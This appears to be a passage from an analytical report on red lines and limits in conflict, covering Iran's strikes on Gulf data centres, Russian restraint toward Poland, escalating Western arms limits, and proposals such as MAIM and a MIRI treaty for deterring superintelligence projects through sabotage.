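Iran was not sparing people in general. In July the Guards claimed to have attacked the quarters of American soldiers in Kuwait, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, July 24, 2026* (2026). At most, the United States could have inferred that Iran was sparing civilian employees, a rule closer to "some gas" than to "no gas". The Stargate video cast doubt even on that, because it included a photograph of technology executives, among them Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, according to TechSpot's *Iran threatens OpenAI-backed Stargate AI data center* (2026). The video's makers may only have wanted to show which companies were involved, but during a dispute over assassinations, a viewer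 could easily have taken the photograph for a list of targets.

### Sending people and attacking them

Schelling's example of a line between equipment and people is American aid to the French in Indochina. It supports a limit on attacks less than it might seem to, because it concerns what a state commits to a war rather than what it attacks. Schelling distinguished the two, writing that nations may agree to limit "the forces they will commit or the targets they will destroy".

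A government decides whether to send soldiers, so if American infantry had appeared in Indochina, everyone would have known that Washington had sent them. An attacker has much less control over who is inside a building it bombs. An engineer who dies in a data centre may have been the target, or may have gone back for a laptop after everyone else left. The side that was attacked can see that someone died, but can't tell from the death whether the attacker has decided to start killing people.

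### Whether destroying machines would be enough

An attacker has more reason to spare people if it can get what it wants by destroying machines. In a conflict over AI, that depends partly on what makes AI systems improve. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in models' abilities. Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and outsiders had usually overestimated how much computing it used. If Kaplan is right, an attacker could destroy a data centre and the most important knowledge would survive in the company's files and its researchers' heads.

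A simple model with invented numbers shows why this might tempt an attacker to kill experts. Suppose a project's strength is its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods, and that efficiency triples every year. If an enemy destroys half of the machines and nobody replaces them, the project will have half the strength it would otherwise have had. If the enemy instead kills enough researchers that efficiency only doubles each year, the loss is smaller at first but keeps growing:

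| Time after the attack | Half the machines destroyed | Researchers killed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 67% |
| 2 years | 50% | 44% |
| 3 years | 50% | 30% |

The percentages give the project's strength relative to what it would have been without an attack. After a little under two years, killing the researchers does more damage to the project than destroying the machines, and this happens sooner if the owners replace some of the machines. Attackers have crossed the line between attacking hardware and attacking people before, most notably by killing Iranian nuclear scientists.

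The model assumes, though, that researchers can improve their methods just as quickly with half the machines. Kaplan gives a reason to doubt this when he also calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since researchers need computers to test their ideas. If losing half the machines also slowed the annual improvement from threefold to twofold, the project would be at 33 per cent of its expected strength after one year and 22 per cent after two. Bombing would then do more damage at every point than killing the researchers would.

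The model also treats the experts as hard to replace. Killing them would not erase their code or the methods they had taught colleagues, and rival companies may already know many of the same techniques. An attacker would have to kill many people, or know which few mattered most, to slow the work by a third.

AI is also doing a growing share of the research, and it needs data centres to do it. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) estimated that AI tools had made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, compared with 1.4 times at the start of the year. With that speedup, losing the tools would slow the work by about 38 per cent, even if no engineers were harmed. The effect is probably larger now, because the companies have much stronger models.

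An attacker would have to destroy enough of the right machines to achieve this. Gulf data centres provide only part of the computing available to American companies. *Iran threatens to turn America's AI boom into an economic nightmare* (Stephen N R, 2026) cites a forecast that the United States will have about half of the world's data centre market by 2030, and notes that Rezaei gave no evidence that Iran could cause the crisis he predicted. An attacker who could reach only a few foreign sites might still expect to gain more by killing a leading researcher.

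If AI takes over most of the research, attackers will have less reason to kill human researchers. The line between hardware and people would then be easier to keep, but a victim would learn little about an attacker's restraint from seeing it kept, because killing the researchers would hardly have slowed the project.

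## Home territory and third countries: Ukraine's suppliers and the Gulf states

A border needs less interpretation than the line between a data centre and the people inside it, because anyone with a map can tell which country a missile landed in. Enemies have used borders as limits before. In the Korean War, American aircraft mostly stayed out of Manchuria, and the other side did not attack American bases in Japan.

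Two recent wars tested whether a border also protects a third country, meaning a state that is not a main belligerent but hosts one's troops, supplies or facilities. By late 2026 Russia had not openly attacked the depots in Poland that supply Ukraine. Iran, by contrast, fired at its Gulf neighbours from the day the United States and Israel attacked it.

### The Polish side of the border

Most Western weapons for Ukraine pass through an airport near Rzeszów in south-eastern Poland, less than 100 kilometres from the Ukrainian border and well within range of Russian cruise missiles. In March 2022 Russia fired about 30 missiles at a training base at Yavoriv, in Ukraine about 25 kilometres from Poland, and said it had destroyed weapons from abroad. Ammunition that was safe at Rzeszów could therefore become a target within hours, once it crossed the border.

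Russia has not attacked the airport at Rzeszów in more than four years. This is good evidence that it recognises a limit, since otherwise it would have hit the airport in the first weeks.

The limit applies only to open attacks. In November 2025 an explosion damaged a Polish railway line that carries supplies towards Ukraine, and Poland blamed Russian intelligence. Estonia blamed Russian intelligence for an August arson attack on a defence contractor's building in Tallinn, according to *Russia threatens European arms factories supplying Ukraine, says they are 'not safe'* (Zadorozhnyy, 2026). Germany accused Moscow of organising an attempted drone attack on Leipzig Airport.

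Russian officials have also begun to talk openly about attacking suppliers. In April 2026 the defence ministry published the locations of companies in Europe that it said were making drones for Ukraine. Former president Dmitry Medvedev called the list a register of potential targets, according to Euronews. In August a former Russian diplomat said in CBS News' *Former senior Russian official warns "unknown sources" could attack U.K. factories* (2026) that British drone factories might be attacked, though not by Russia. In September the foreign ministry's spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called any European factory that arms Ukraine a potential target.

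Arms factories that supply Ukraine are easy to recognise as a class of target. But they had been supplying Ukraine for years, and it was unclear from the threats what further act would bring an attack.

### Three missiles and a drone

In July 2026 a Russian missile exploded near a Polish village. Donald Tusk, the prime minister, saw no reason to think Russia had targeted Poland, according to The Irish Times' *Nato says it will ‘defend territory’ after Russian missile crashes in Poland* (2026). On 20 November three Russian cruise missiles fell in south-eastern Poland, about 35 kilometres from where troops from countries supporting Ukraine were holding exercises. This time Tusk said it was probably an intentional provocation, according to ABC News' *Russian missile incident in Poland poses a new challenge to NATO* (2026).

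Others disagreed about whether the attack was deliberate. The Polish defence minister said Russia was "also attacking" Poland through Ukrainian territory, according to Jagnieża's *Rockets and a drone. Several Russian objects entered Poland* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War also judged the attack deliberate, according to NV's *Kremlin seeks to normalize attacks* (2026). President Trump called it a "mistake", according to a Washington Post headline listed in Semblen's *Three Russian missiles hit Poland; no-fly zone planned*.

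Three missiles straying into Poland are weaker evidence of intent than they seem. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of straying, independently of the others, all three would stray one time in a million. But missiles in the same raid may share a flight plan or fly through the same jamming, so a single cause could send all of them off course. The exercises nearby are harder to explain by chance.

Three days later a Russian surveillance drone briefly crossed into Poland. Polish forces had permission to shoot it down but held their fire, partly because debris might have hurt people below. The drone turned back. Reuters' *Poland blames Russia for drone incursion* (2026) quotes a deputy defence minister who assumed this incursion was intentional too.

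NATO members observe a territorial limit of their own by not shooting down Russian missiles over Ukraine. Poland's foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, argued that doing so at Ukraine's request would count as self-defence, but NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, said on 1 December that the allies had reached no consensus. By then NATO had sent a surveillance plane and was considering what else to deploy. Poland was preparing a no-fly zone along its eastern border. The Institute for the Study of War warned that NATO risked raising the threshold at which it responds. When an incident brings only a surveillance plane and a diplomatic protest, Russia has some reason to think the next one will be safe.

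Ukraine has also taken the war into other countries. On 22 November it sank a Russian warship in a Libyan port. The target was plainly Russian and military, but Libya also had no powerful ally likely to join the war on its behalf.

### Why Iran did not spare its neighbours

Iran fired thousands of missiles and drones at the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Defenders intercepted the vast majority, but some hit airports, hotels and data centres, according to Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers* (2026). The article suggests Iran may have hit the data centres to punish the UAE for its ties with the United States, or simply because they were easy to hit.

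Four differences might explain why Iran attacked the Gulf states while Russia held back from Poland:

| | NATO countries supplying Ukraine | Gulf states hosting American forces |
|---|---|---|
| Alliance guarantee | A treaty under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all | No comparable treaty, though an American order of 2025 promised to protect Qatar |
| Expected retaliation | Up to 32 countries could enter the war | The strongest likely opponent was already bombing Iran |
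| Attacker's stakes | Russia had started the war and could stop it | Iran's government was under direct attack |
| Host's open role | Governments announced arms deliveries | The UAE and Saudi Arabia had said that nobody could attack Iran from their territory |

A guarantee matters mainly because of whom it would bring into the war. The American guarantee to Qatar did little to deter Iran from firing on it, because the United States was already fighting Iran. An open Russian attack on Poland, by contrast, could put Russia at war with NATO as well as Ukraine.

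Publicly helping the enemy does not explain which host countries were attacked. Russia did not bomb Rzeszów, although Poland was openly helping Ukraine, while Iran attacked the UAE, which was not publicly helping Iran's enemies. Iran even attacked Oman, which had mediated between Tehran and Washington. But the Gulf states hosted bases belonging to a country that was bombing Iran, while American troops in Poland were not fighting Russia. Iran also had no reliable way to check whether its neighbours were keeping their promises about how their territory would be used.

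The attacker's stakes probably mattered too. RAND's warning that threats may not restrain an enemy that fears for its survival fits Iran better than Russia. It also implies that Russian restraint should weaken if the war goes badly. In December, Rutte described Russia as desperate and losing more than 50,000 men a month, killed or wounded, and the incidents in Poland had become more serious by then. But Rutte had an obvious reason to say so, and Russia might instead have grown bolder because earlier incidents had so few consequences for it.

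Comparing these two wars cannot separate the effect of the attacker's stakes from that of its fear of retaliation, because Iran had more at stake than Russia and also less to lose by widening the war.

### How the Gulf states and the Security Council responded

The Gulf states took their case to the United Nations, where Iran was more isolated than the countries that had attacked it. On 11 March the Security Council adopted Resolution 2817 (Arab News, *UN Security Council adopts resolution demanding end to Iran strikes*, 2026) by 13 votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. Bahrain submitted it on behalf of the Gulf Cooperation Council and Jordan, according to Global Issues' *Security Council adopts Gulf-backed resolution condemning Iran attacks; Russia bid fails* (2026). Middle East Eye's *UN Security Council condemns Iran attacks on Gulf* (2026) reports that 135 countries sponsored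 it.

The resolution demanded that Iran immediately stop attacking its neighbours, directly or through proxies. It named Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Jordan, according to Jewish Virtual Library's *UN Security Council Resolution Condemning Iranian Attacks on Gulf States* (2026). It did not mention the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "blatant misuse" of the Council, according to AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026). A Russian draft that called on all sides to de-escalate failed.

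Iran justified many of its attacks by pointing to American bases and companies, but the resolution treated them as attacks on seven sovereign countries. Even China and Russia, which objected that the resolution did not mention the United States and Israel, did not veto it. Iran was still attacking its neighbours in July despite the condemnation.

### Which limits on weapons gave way

Ukraine's suppliers set limits of their own but dropped many of them over time. President Biden said in March 2022 that sending planes and tanks with American crews would mean a third world war. Western countries later sent planes and tanks, but without crews.

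| Date | What changed | Approximate range | Where Ukraine could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | The United States sends HIMARS rocket launchers | 80 km | Inside Ukraine |
| January 2023 | Britain, Germany and the United States promise tanks | Not applicable | Inside Ukraine |
| May 2023 | Britain sends Storm Shadow cruise missiles | 250 km | Inside Ukraine |
| October 2023 | Ukraine fires its first American ATACMS missiles | 165 km | Inside Ukraine |
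| April 2024 | Ukraine fires a longer-range version of ATACMS | 300 km | Inside Ukraine |
| May 2024 | The United States allows rocket attacks across the border near Kharkiv | 80 km | Russian forces just over the border |
| November 2024 | The United States allows ATACMS attacks inside Russia, and Ukraine also fires Storm Shadow there | 300 km | Parts of Russia near the border |

Suppliers raised the limits on range step by step, much as Schelling would have predicted. Nothing makes 80 kilometres a more natural place to stop than 165, so each new range was only a little harder to justify than the last. But the increases were not automatic, and in late 2025 President Trump declined to supply Tomahawk missiles, which can fly about 1,600 kilometres.

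Tanks are a different kind of weapon from rocket launchers, but the refusal to send Ukraine Western tanks lasted only 11 months. A limit based on an easily recognised category can still not be worth keeping. In this case, suppliers wanted Ukraine to retake territory, and tanks would help it do so.

The ban on firing American weapons into Russia lasted 27 months. It too followed a clear line, the border, but by May 2024 Russian troops were attacking Kharkiv from just across it, and the ban protected them there. The first exception covered only those troops. Washington gave wider permission in November, after North Korean soldiers had joined Russia's forces. Both times, it could present the change as a response to something Russia had done.

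The ban also covered only weapons made by Ukraine's suppliers, and Ukraine had long been hitting Russian territory with its own drones. This made the ban less valuable to Russia than a ban on all attacks on its territory, and gave Moscow less reason to offer anything in return.

Russia answered the November decision by firing a new type of missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It threatened Ukraine's suppliers but again struck only Ukraine.

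Analysts disagree about what to conclude from this history. After Ukraine retook Kherson in November 2022, the Russia specialist Nigel Gould-Davies argued that Russia has no red lines, only a changing set of options with different risks and benefits. On this view, no particular weapon would automatically trigger a nuclear response, and the West should try to influence how Moscow sees those risks. A later article from Defense Priorities, an American think tank, acknowledged that Western tanks, F-16s and ATACMS had reached Ukraine despite nuclear threats, but argued that Russian red lines still mattered.

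Gould-Davies is right that a red line does not operate by itself, since somebody has to decide to respond. But the record of unpunished steps is a biased sample, because Western governments chose steps they expected Russia to tolerate, took them one at a time and waited to see what happened. Nobody knows how Russia would have reacted if all the weapons in the table had arrived in March 2022. The threats also delayed deliveries, since Ukraine waited 20 months for its first ATACMS.

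### Whether the bar on combat troops held

By 1 December 2026, 57 months into the war, no NATO government had openly sent combat troops to Ukraine. This limit had lasted longer than any in the table.

Ukraine's suppliers send material but no people, a limit similar to the American one in Indochina. A Russian general can tell a foreign tank with a Ukrainian crew from a foreign brigade.

There were small exceptions. American documents that leaked in 2023 listed fewer than 100 special forces personnel from NATO countries in Ukraine. Russia complained but did not treat their presence as the start of a war with NATO, much as Washington had kept quiet about Soviet pilots in Korea.

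Russia's side did not keep to the same limit. More than 10,000 North Korean soldiers joined its forces in late 2024, mostly to fight in Russia's Kursk region. The West responded by letting Ukraine fire missiles into Russia rather than sending soldiers. Its limit did not depend on Russia's allies following the same rule, because NATO governments still had their own reasons for avoiding a war with Russia.

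The troops exercising in Poland in November 2026 were rehearsing a mission that would begin after the war. France said the force could deploy "tomorrow if necessary" (Livingstone, 2026, *‘Not an accident’*). "No troops before the war ends" is a less clear rule than "no troops", because the two sides might disagree about whether the war had ended if a ceasefire began to break down. Soldiers who had arrived as peacekeepers could then find themselves in combat.

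### How states get round a red line

Dan Altman, an American political scientist, studies how governments gain ground without crossing the lines their opponents have drawn. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman 2015) describes a crisis more as a search for gaps in those lines than as a contest of nerve. One side looks for something it can take by fait accompli, seizing it outright and leaving the opponent to accept the loss or start shooting. The other side tries to draw red lines that leave no such gaps.

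In the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, one of Altman's cases, the Soviet Union cut the roads and railways to West Berlin without attacking anyone. The Western powers flew in supplies, also without attacking anyone, and the Soviets would have had to shoot down aircraft to stop them.

Altman argues that four weaknesses make a red line easier to exploit. The wars in this section offer an example of each:

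| Weakness | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Nothing distinguishes the line from nearby alternatives | A maximum missile range of 80 km |
| Imprecise | Nobody can say exactly which acts cross it | A warning against becoming "directly involved" in a war |
| Incomplete | It leaves another way to get the same result | A ban on firing American missiles into Russia, when Ukraine can use its own drones |
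| Unverifiable | The defender cannot establish whether anyone crossed it | A rule against attacking arms factories, when "unknown sources" set one on fire |

An arbitrary line lacks a focal point, so that weakness is Schelling's argument from the defender's side. Even a focal line can fail because of the other three weaknesses. NATO's border, for example, is precise and obvious, but its members find it harder to agree on a response to arson than to an invasion.

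Altman tested the theory on every seizure of territory by fait accompli since 1918. Two-thirds took a grey area, meaning an ambiguous stretch of border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. How much this supports the theory depends on how common grey areas are. If they made up two-thirds of all disputed territory, states would seize them that often by chance.

The theory also assumes that both sides are reluctant to shoot first. A review in South Asian Voices objects that this does not describe India and Pakistan. When Pakistani troops quietly occupied Indian positions at Kargil in 1999, India began firing as soon as it discovered them. The reviewer thinks that fear of nuclear escalation explains more of what followed, including India's decision to keep the fighting on its own side of the line dividing Kashmir.

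This objection helps explain the difference between Russia and Iran. Russia and NATO were not openly shooting at each other, so Russia could gain from methods that left responsibility unclear. The United States was already bombing Iran, so Iran had no such peace to preserve, and it usually claimed its strikes.

Announcing a better line is not always enough. Three weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Altman and Powers (2022) warned in *When Redlines Fail* that an adversary can ignore a red line, though they did not recommend giving up red lines. Choosing a line also involves trade-offs. Altman and Miller examine governments that try to stop a rival from getting nuclear weapons. Such a government might threaten to act when the rival enriches uranium, builds a weapon or tests one. Each choice gives the rival different ways to advance its programme while limiting the punishment.

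### Computing in someone else's country

A data centre may stand in one country, belong to a company from another and serve users in several more. The Amazon sites that Iran hit were in the UAE and Bahrain, but their owner was American and served customers of many kinds. Iran could describe an attack on them as a blow against America, while for the host governments it was an attack on their own countries. A bank or ministry in a fourth country that rented servers there might have seen only that its systems had failed.

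UNIDIR points out that the computing behind an army's operations can be outside its own country, and could be spread across several neutral states. An enemy that wanted to cut it off might have to attack far from the fighting, which could widen the war.

Whether such an attack looks restrained depends partly on what else the attacker could have hit. Iran's missiles cannot reach the continental United States, so Washington learned nothing about Iranian restraint when none landed there. The United States and China can reach each other's territory. If either destroyed the other's computing in a third country but left the other's homeland alone, the country attacked would have good evidence that the attacker was observing a limit, and both could see the border that marked it.

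The host country would have no reason to call an attack on a foreign-owned data centre restraint, since the attack fell on its own homeland. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival would be 90 per cent likely to go to war if an attacker bombed its data centres at home, and 50 per cent likely if the attacker bombed one that its companies owned abroad. Choosing the foreign site lowers the risk of that war by 40 percentage points. If the host is a small state with no allies, the chance of provoking another, equally destructive war might be 5 per cent, so the foreign site is the safer choice. If the host belongs to a strong alliance, that chance might be 60 per cent, and striking the rival directly would have been safer.

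An attacker has less to gain from avoiding the owner's territory once the two are openly at war. Striking in a third country still risks adding enemies, unless the host's most powerful protector is already fighting, as in the Gulf.

Destroying a data centre abroad may also slow a rival's AI project less than destroying one in the rival's own country. Most of the computing in Pilz and colleagues' estimate was in the United States, and a company can often move its work when one region fails. An attacker might still hit a foreign site as a warning.

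Defence treaties usually protect territory, regardless of who owns the buildings on it. NATO's treaty would cover a missile strike on a data centre in Norway even if an American company owned the servers and the users were in Asia, but it does not cover the same company's data centre in Bahrain. Governments that want their foreign computing to be safer could therefore put it in countries with strong alliances, though those countries would be accepting a new reason for someone to attack them. The data centres would still face arson and malware, where the attacker is not obvious.

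The United States could instead promise to defend particular sites abroad. A promise to protect "American AI infrastructure" would be imprecise, because an Abu Dhabi company is building Stargate UAE for an American one. A promise to defend everything inside the UAE's borders would be much clearer, but it would also commit the United States to defending hotels and airports.

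## Proposals to deter AI projects by sabotage

Iran attacked data centres in a war that had not started over AI. Some strategists expect states to attack data centres because of the AI being built inside. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named this prospect Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side knows that the other could destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

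Hendrycks and colleagues' argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. A state that built it alone might be able to disarm its rivals or dictate terms to them. If that state lost control of the AI, the rivals would be in danger anyway. Either way, they have a motive to stop the project. They also have the means, because nobody can currently defend a data centre above ground against hypersonic missiles, and hackers or bribed insiders can get at the software. Burying the computers would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that a state bidding for dominance through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it is finished.

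The red line in this proposal is the bid for dominance. The limits are whatever the saboteur would hold back from doing in response.

### What each step asks the victim to recognise

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks in a ladder of five steps:

| Step | Examples | Limit the victim would have to recognise |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages, spying on their devices and buildings | The intruder looks but does no damage |
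| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model's weights, spoiling training runs, making chips fail more often | The damage stays small and secret |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code, cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants | The attacker uses code but no explosives |
| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants | The attacker hits only what the AI project needs |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centres, threats to things unrelated to AI | None that the ladder names |

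The first limit is as hard to see here as in other cyber intrusions. The ladder also puts stealing a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) on the same step as sabotage. This has some logic, because theft would narrow the gap between the two states. But a government that regards copying files as spying would not notice that its rival had moved up a step.

Covert sabotage shares a weakness with Stuxnet in that the victim may mistake it for a malfunction. Hendrycks and colleagues count this as an advantage. Training runs vary by chance even without bugs, which makes sabotage harder to detect.

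The line between cyberattacks and physical attacks is the best of the four. The steps on either side of it, overt sabotage and physical attack, have the same targets and differ only in method, and governments have so far responded more mildly to cyberattacks. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, and they want states to improve their cyberattacks to avoid needing such strikes.

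Above that line, the steps of the ladder are less distinct. The top two differ partly in whether the attacker hits some data centres or many, and a country that has lost 3 of its 40 sites cannot tell which is happening. Threatening something unrelated to AI would be a difference in kind.

The ladder leaves out attacks on people. But Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ranks by severity what China might do to stop an American project, and puts frequent assassinations of leading researchers below missile strikes on data centres. A government that had learned the first ladder would find no place on it for the murder of a researcher, while one that had learned Delaney's would see the murder as less severe than bombing. RAND's complaint that escalation ladders rank acts with no agreed order applies here, even though both lists come from people working on the same proposal.

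### Stating the ladder in advance

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI powers to explain the escalation ladder to each other openly, so that nobody misreads a cyberattack as the start of something larger. Schelling's story of the two air passengers and the highest hill supports this proposal. A government that has heard its rival describe "overt sabotage, then physical attack" has at least one suggestion about where the fighting might stop, even if it rejected the scheme at the time.

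Announcing a readiness to sabotage makes real sabotage easier to interpret, but training runs also fail on their own, and the announcement makes developers more likely to mistake ordinary bugs for sabotage. Suppose that 80 per cent of sabotaged runs and 20 per cent of untouched ones disappoint their developers. If the developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that a rival is interfering, a disappointing run should raise their estimate to 31 per cent. If the rival's announcement had already raised their initial estimate to 40 per cent, the same run would bring it to 73 per cent.

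In *AI Security Priorities*, the American security specialists Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say that the United States has not stated how it would respond to the theft of model weights or the sabotage of AI infrastructure, and that adversaries may conclude that such attacks are an acceptable risk. They propose a detailed, largely classified internal policy and a short public statement that is deliberately less specific.

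A vague threat of retaliation keeps the defender's options open, but it gives the attacker less reason to observe limits. If Beijing knew that Washington would answer a cyberattack with sanctions and a bombing with a bombing, it would have a strong reason to use only cyberattacks. If it knew only that Washington would respond somehow, it would have less to gain from holding back.

### Moving data centres away from cities

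During the Cold War the superpowers placed missile silos and command posts far from large cities. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to do the same with large AI data centres, so that an attack on one would not endanger a city.

Building data centres in remote places would help a victim recognise an attack limited to AI. A missile strike on a lone desert campus would leave much less doubt about its target than the bombing of industrial towns did in 1940. Delaney suggests keeping data centres away from critical civilian and military infrastructure as well as from people. This separation would matter for power plants, which are among the targets on the ladder. If a campus has its own generators, an attacker can cut power to the computers without blacking out a town.

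Remote land can still contain military targets. Cheyenne, Wyoming, has several large data centres and an air force base that controls about 150 nuclear missile silos on the surrounding plains. For most of its flight, a long-range missile aimed at the data centres would look like one aimed at the silos.

Distance from a city also does not protect people who depend on the servers. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will spare data centres that only run AI services for consumers, but the same building can be used to train a new model one month and answer customers' questions the next. One physical difference between the two uses is the cabling they need. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but could hardly train anything large. An inspector could check the cables,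 but they would not be visible in satellite images.

Putting data centres in the desert would also mean that an attack on them killed fewer people and did less harm to the attacker's reputation. Supporters of MAIM partly intend this, because a threat is more believable when carrying it out would be less terrible. A government that moved its data centres there without accepting the scheme would make its most valuable computers easier to attack.

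### Objections to the red line

A nuclear attack is a single, unmistakable event that radar can detect. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI development has no such event. The United States might move towards superintelligence gradually, with no clear point at which China could say that it had gone too far. Developers might also hide the work or spread it over many sites. Even if they worked in the open, a rival might be unable to judge how dangerous the resulting AI was.

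Hendrycks has proposed a more definite line, which he calls an intelligence recursion. A state would cross it by having thousands of AIs do AI research with no human involvement. David Abecassis, giving his own views in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM*, tests this line against three conditions. Nobody should be able to reach superintelligence without crossing it, a rival should be able to monitor it, and a government should be able to state it clearly.

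He finds problems with all three. The help AI gives researchers increases smoothly, so no single increase marks the change to full automation. A model trained to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, whatever its developers intended. Better tools and further tuning can improve models a good deal after training, in ways their developers fail to predict. A foreign intelligence service would know even less than the developers. Once a recursion is under way, the rival may have very little time left to act.

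The MIRI essay also argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage gives states the leverage to demand inspections, but a state needs inspections, or an equally good substitute, to know when to carry out the threat. It could instead use a threat unrelated to AI to demand inspections, but states usually resist that kind of blackmail.

AI researchers have run into the same difficulty with red lines for their own industry. The interviewees in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided on whether such lines would work, and even supporters saw problems in applying them. One pointed out that software which optimises other software is already a sort of machine improving machines. Another said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to mark. For example,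 a limit on the number of chips is easy to state and check, but only loosely connected with an intelligence explosion.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that a recursion is specific enough to be useful, and that in most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the power grid. States could begin with a vague line and make it more precise through regular talks. If talks failed, the other side would learn from the first acts of sabotage that it had crossed the line.

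The power grid is a weaker precedent than it looks. Nobody knows how large a blackout would have to be for the United States to retaliate, but everyone would know that a blackout had happened. Outsiders might not know whether research had been fully automated, because they would have to notice when human contributions stopped mattering.

The point about ambiguity is still partly right. A state unsure where the line is may stay well back from it, as Russian pilots do near NATO airspace in Delaney's example. This works better when the state loses little by staying back. A government that expects to lose a race by slowing down will want to know exactly how far it can go.

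### Objections to the limits on the response

Even with a perfect red line, sabotage might not stay limited, partly because the lower steps may achieve too little. According to the MIRI essay, developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. In the AI war games Abecassis took part in, the American and Chinese teams often secretly sabotaged each other, and both projects continued more slowly. If sabotage cost a project two weeks in every quarter, work planned for 24 months would take about 28.

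A saboteur in that position has to accept the delay or escalate. Abecassis describes this escalation as a change from denial, which makes the project fail, to punishment, which makes the country suffer until it gives the project up. Punishment has no natural limit, because anything the country values could be a target.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make a related objection in a commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. They argue that a state loses about as much by giving up an AI project as by having a rival wreck it, so the threat gives the state little reason to stop. It may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails.

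The sabotage could also provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as allowing a nuclear response to a severe enough cyberattack. That threat might deter China from sabotage if its leaders prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Delaney adds that an attack on AI infrastructure may look more serious than the attacker intended, because the infrastructure is so closely tied to a country's economic and military power.

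He also attaches probabilities to the argument. He thinks it about 70 per cent likely that China would expect a lone American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happened, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 per cent chance of the outcome that Hendrycks and colleagues predict. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China makes such an attack and the United States does not back down. These are one analyst's guesses, but if they are right, the scheme leads to an unresolved confrontation about two times for every three that it works.

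Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates the risk of escalation. They argue that states with poor information about a rival's progress would be tempted to attack early even if no one had written a paper about it, and that an agreed escalation ladder, inspections and talks would make this less dangerous. In reply to Rehman, they say sabotage can be worthwhile without stopping a project, because it could push the rival towards safer methods or make it divert money from research to protection.

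Both replies have some force, but a third weakens the first two. Wildeford and Delaney objected that victims might not know who attacked them. Hendrycks and Khoja say this doesn't matter, because the risk of sabotage deters whoever is behind it. Even if that is true, a victim cannot judge what an unknown attacker is holding back, and a government can hardly learn from early sabotage that it has crossed a line if it doesn't know whose line it was. With only two AI powers, the victim could guess who attacked, but Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since Russia cannot otherwise compete.

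### A treaty that says when force may be used

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) proposes a treaty that would put the red line and the limits in writing. The United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and would require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient methods.

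These lines would be crossed much earlier than a recursion, and inspectors could check them. In doubtful cases, the draft would give a government accused of cheating 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The government would also have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the treaty's governing council calling for an inspection.

Article XII covers the use of force. If there is credible evidence that any state is working towards superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or is about to, a member may take what the draft calls Protective Actions. These range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. They are a last resort, after measures such as sanctions and visa bans, except in an emergency. The article applies to states that never joined, and to those that have left. It sets several limits on the attacker:

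| Limit in Article XII | How the victim could recognise it |
|---|---|
| No annexation, permanent occupation or regime change | Easily, since troops and borders are visible |
| A public statement names the targets and the conditions for stopping | By comparing the statement with the damage |
| The attacks stop once the threat is gone | Only after they have stopped |
| The attacker reduces harm to civilians "wherever practical" | With difficulty, since this is a matter of degree |

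The article's main advantage over secret sabotage is the public statement. The attacker has to identify itself, so the victim knows whose restraint to judge, and a strike on anything outside the list would break a stated promise. But the attacker may delay the statement until "security permits", and a state using malware to ruin a training run would have good reason to wait until the malware stopped working.

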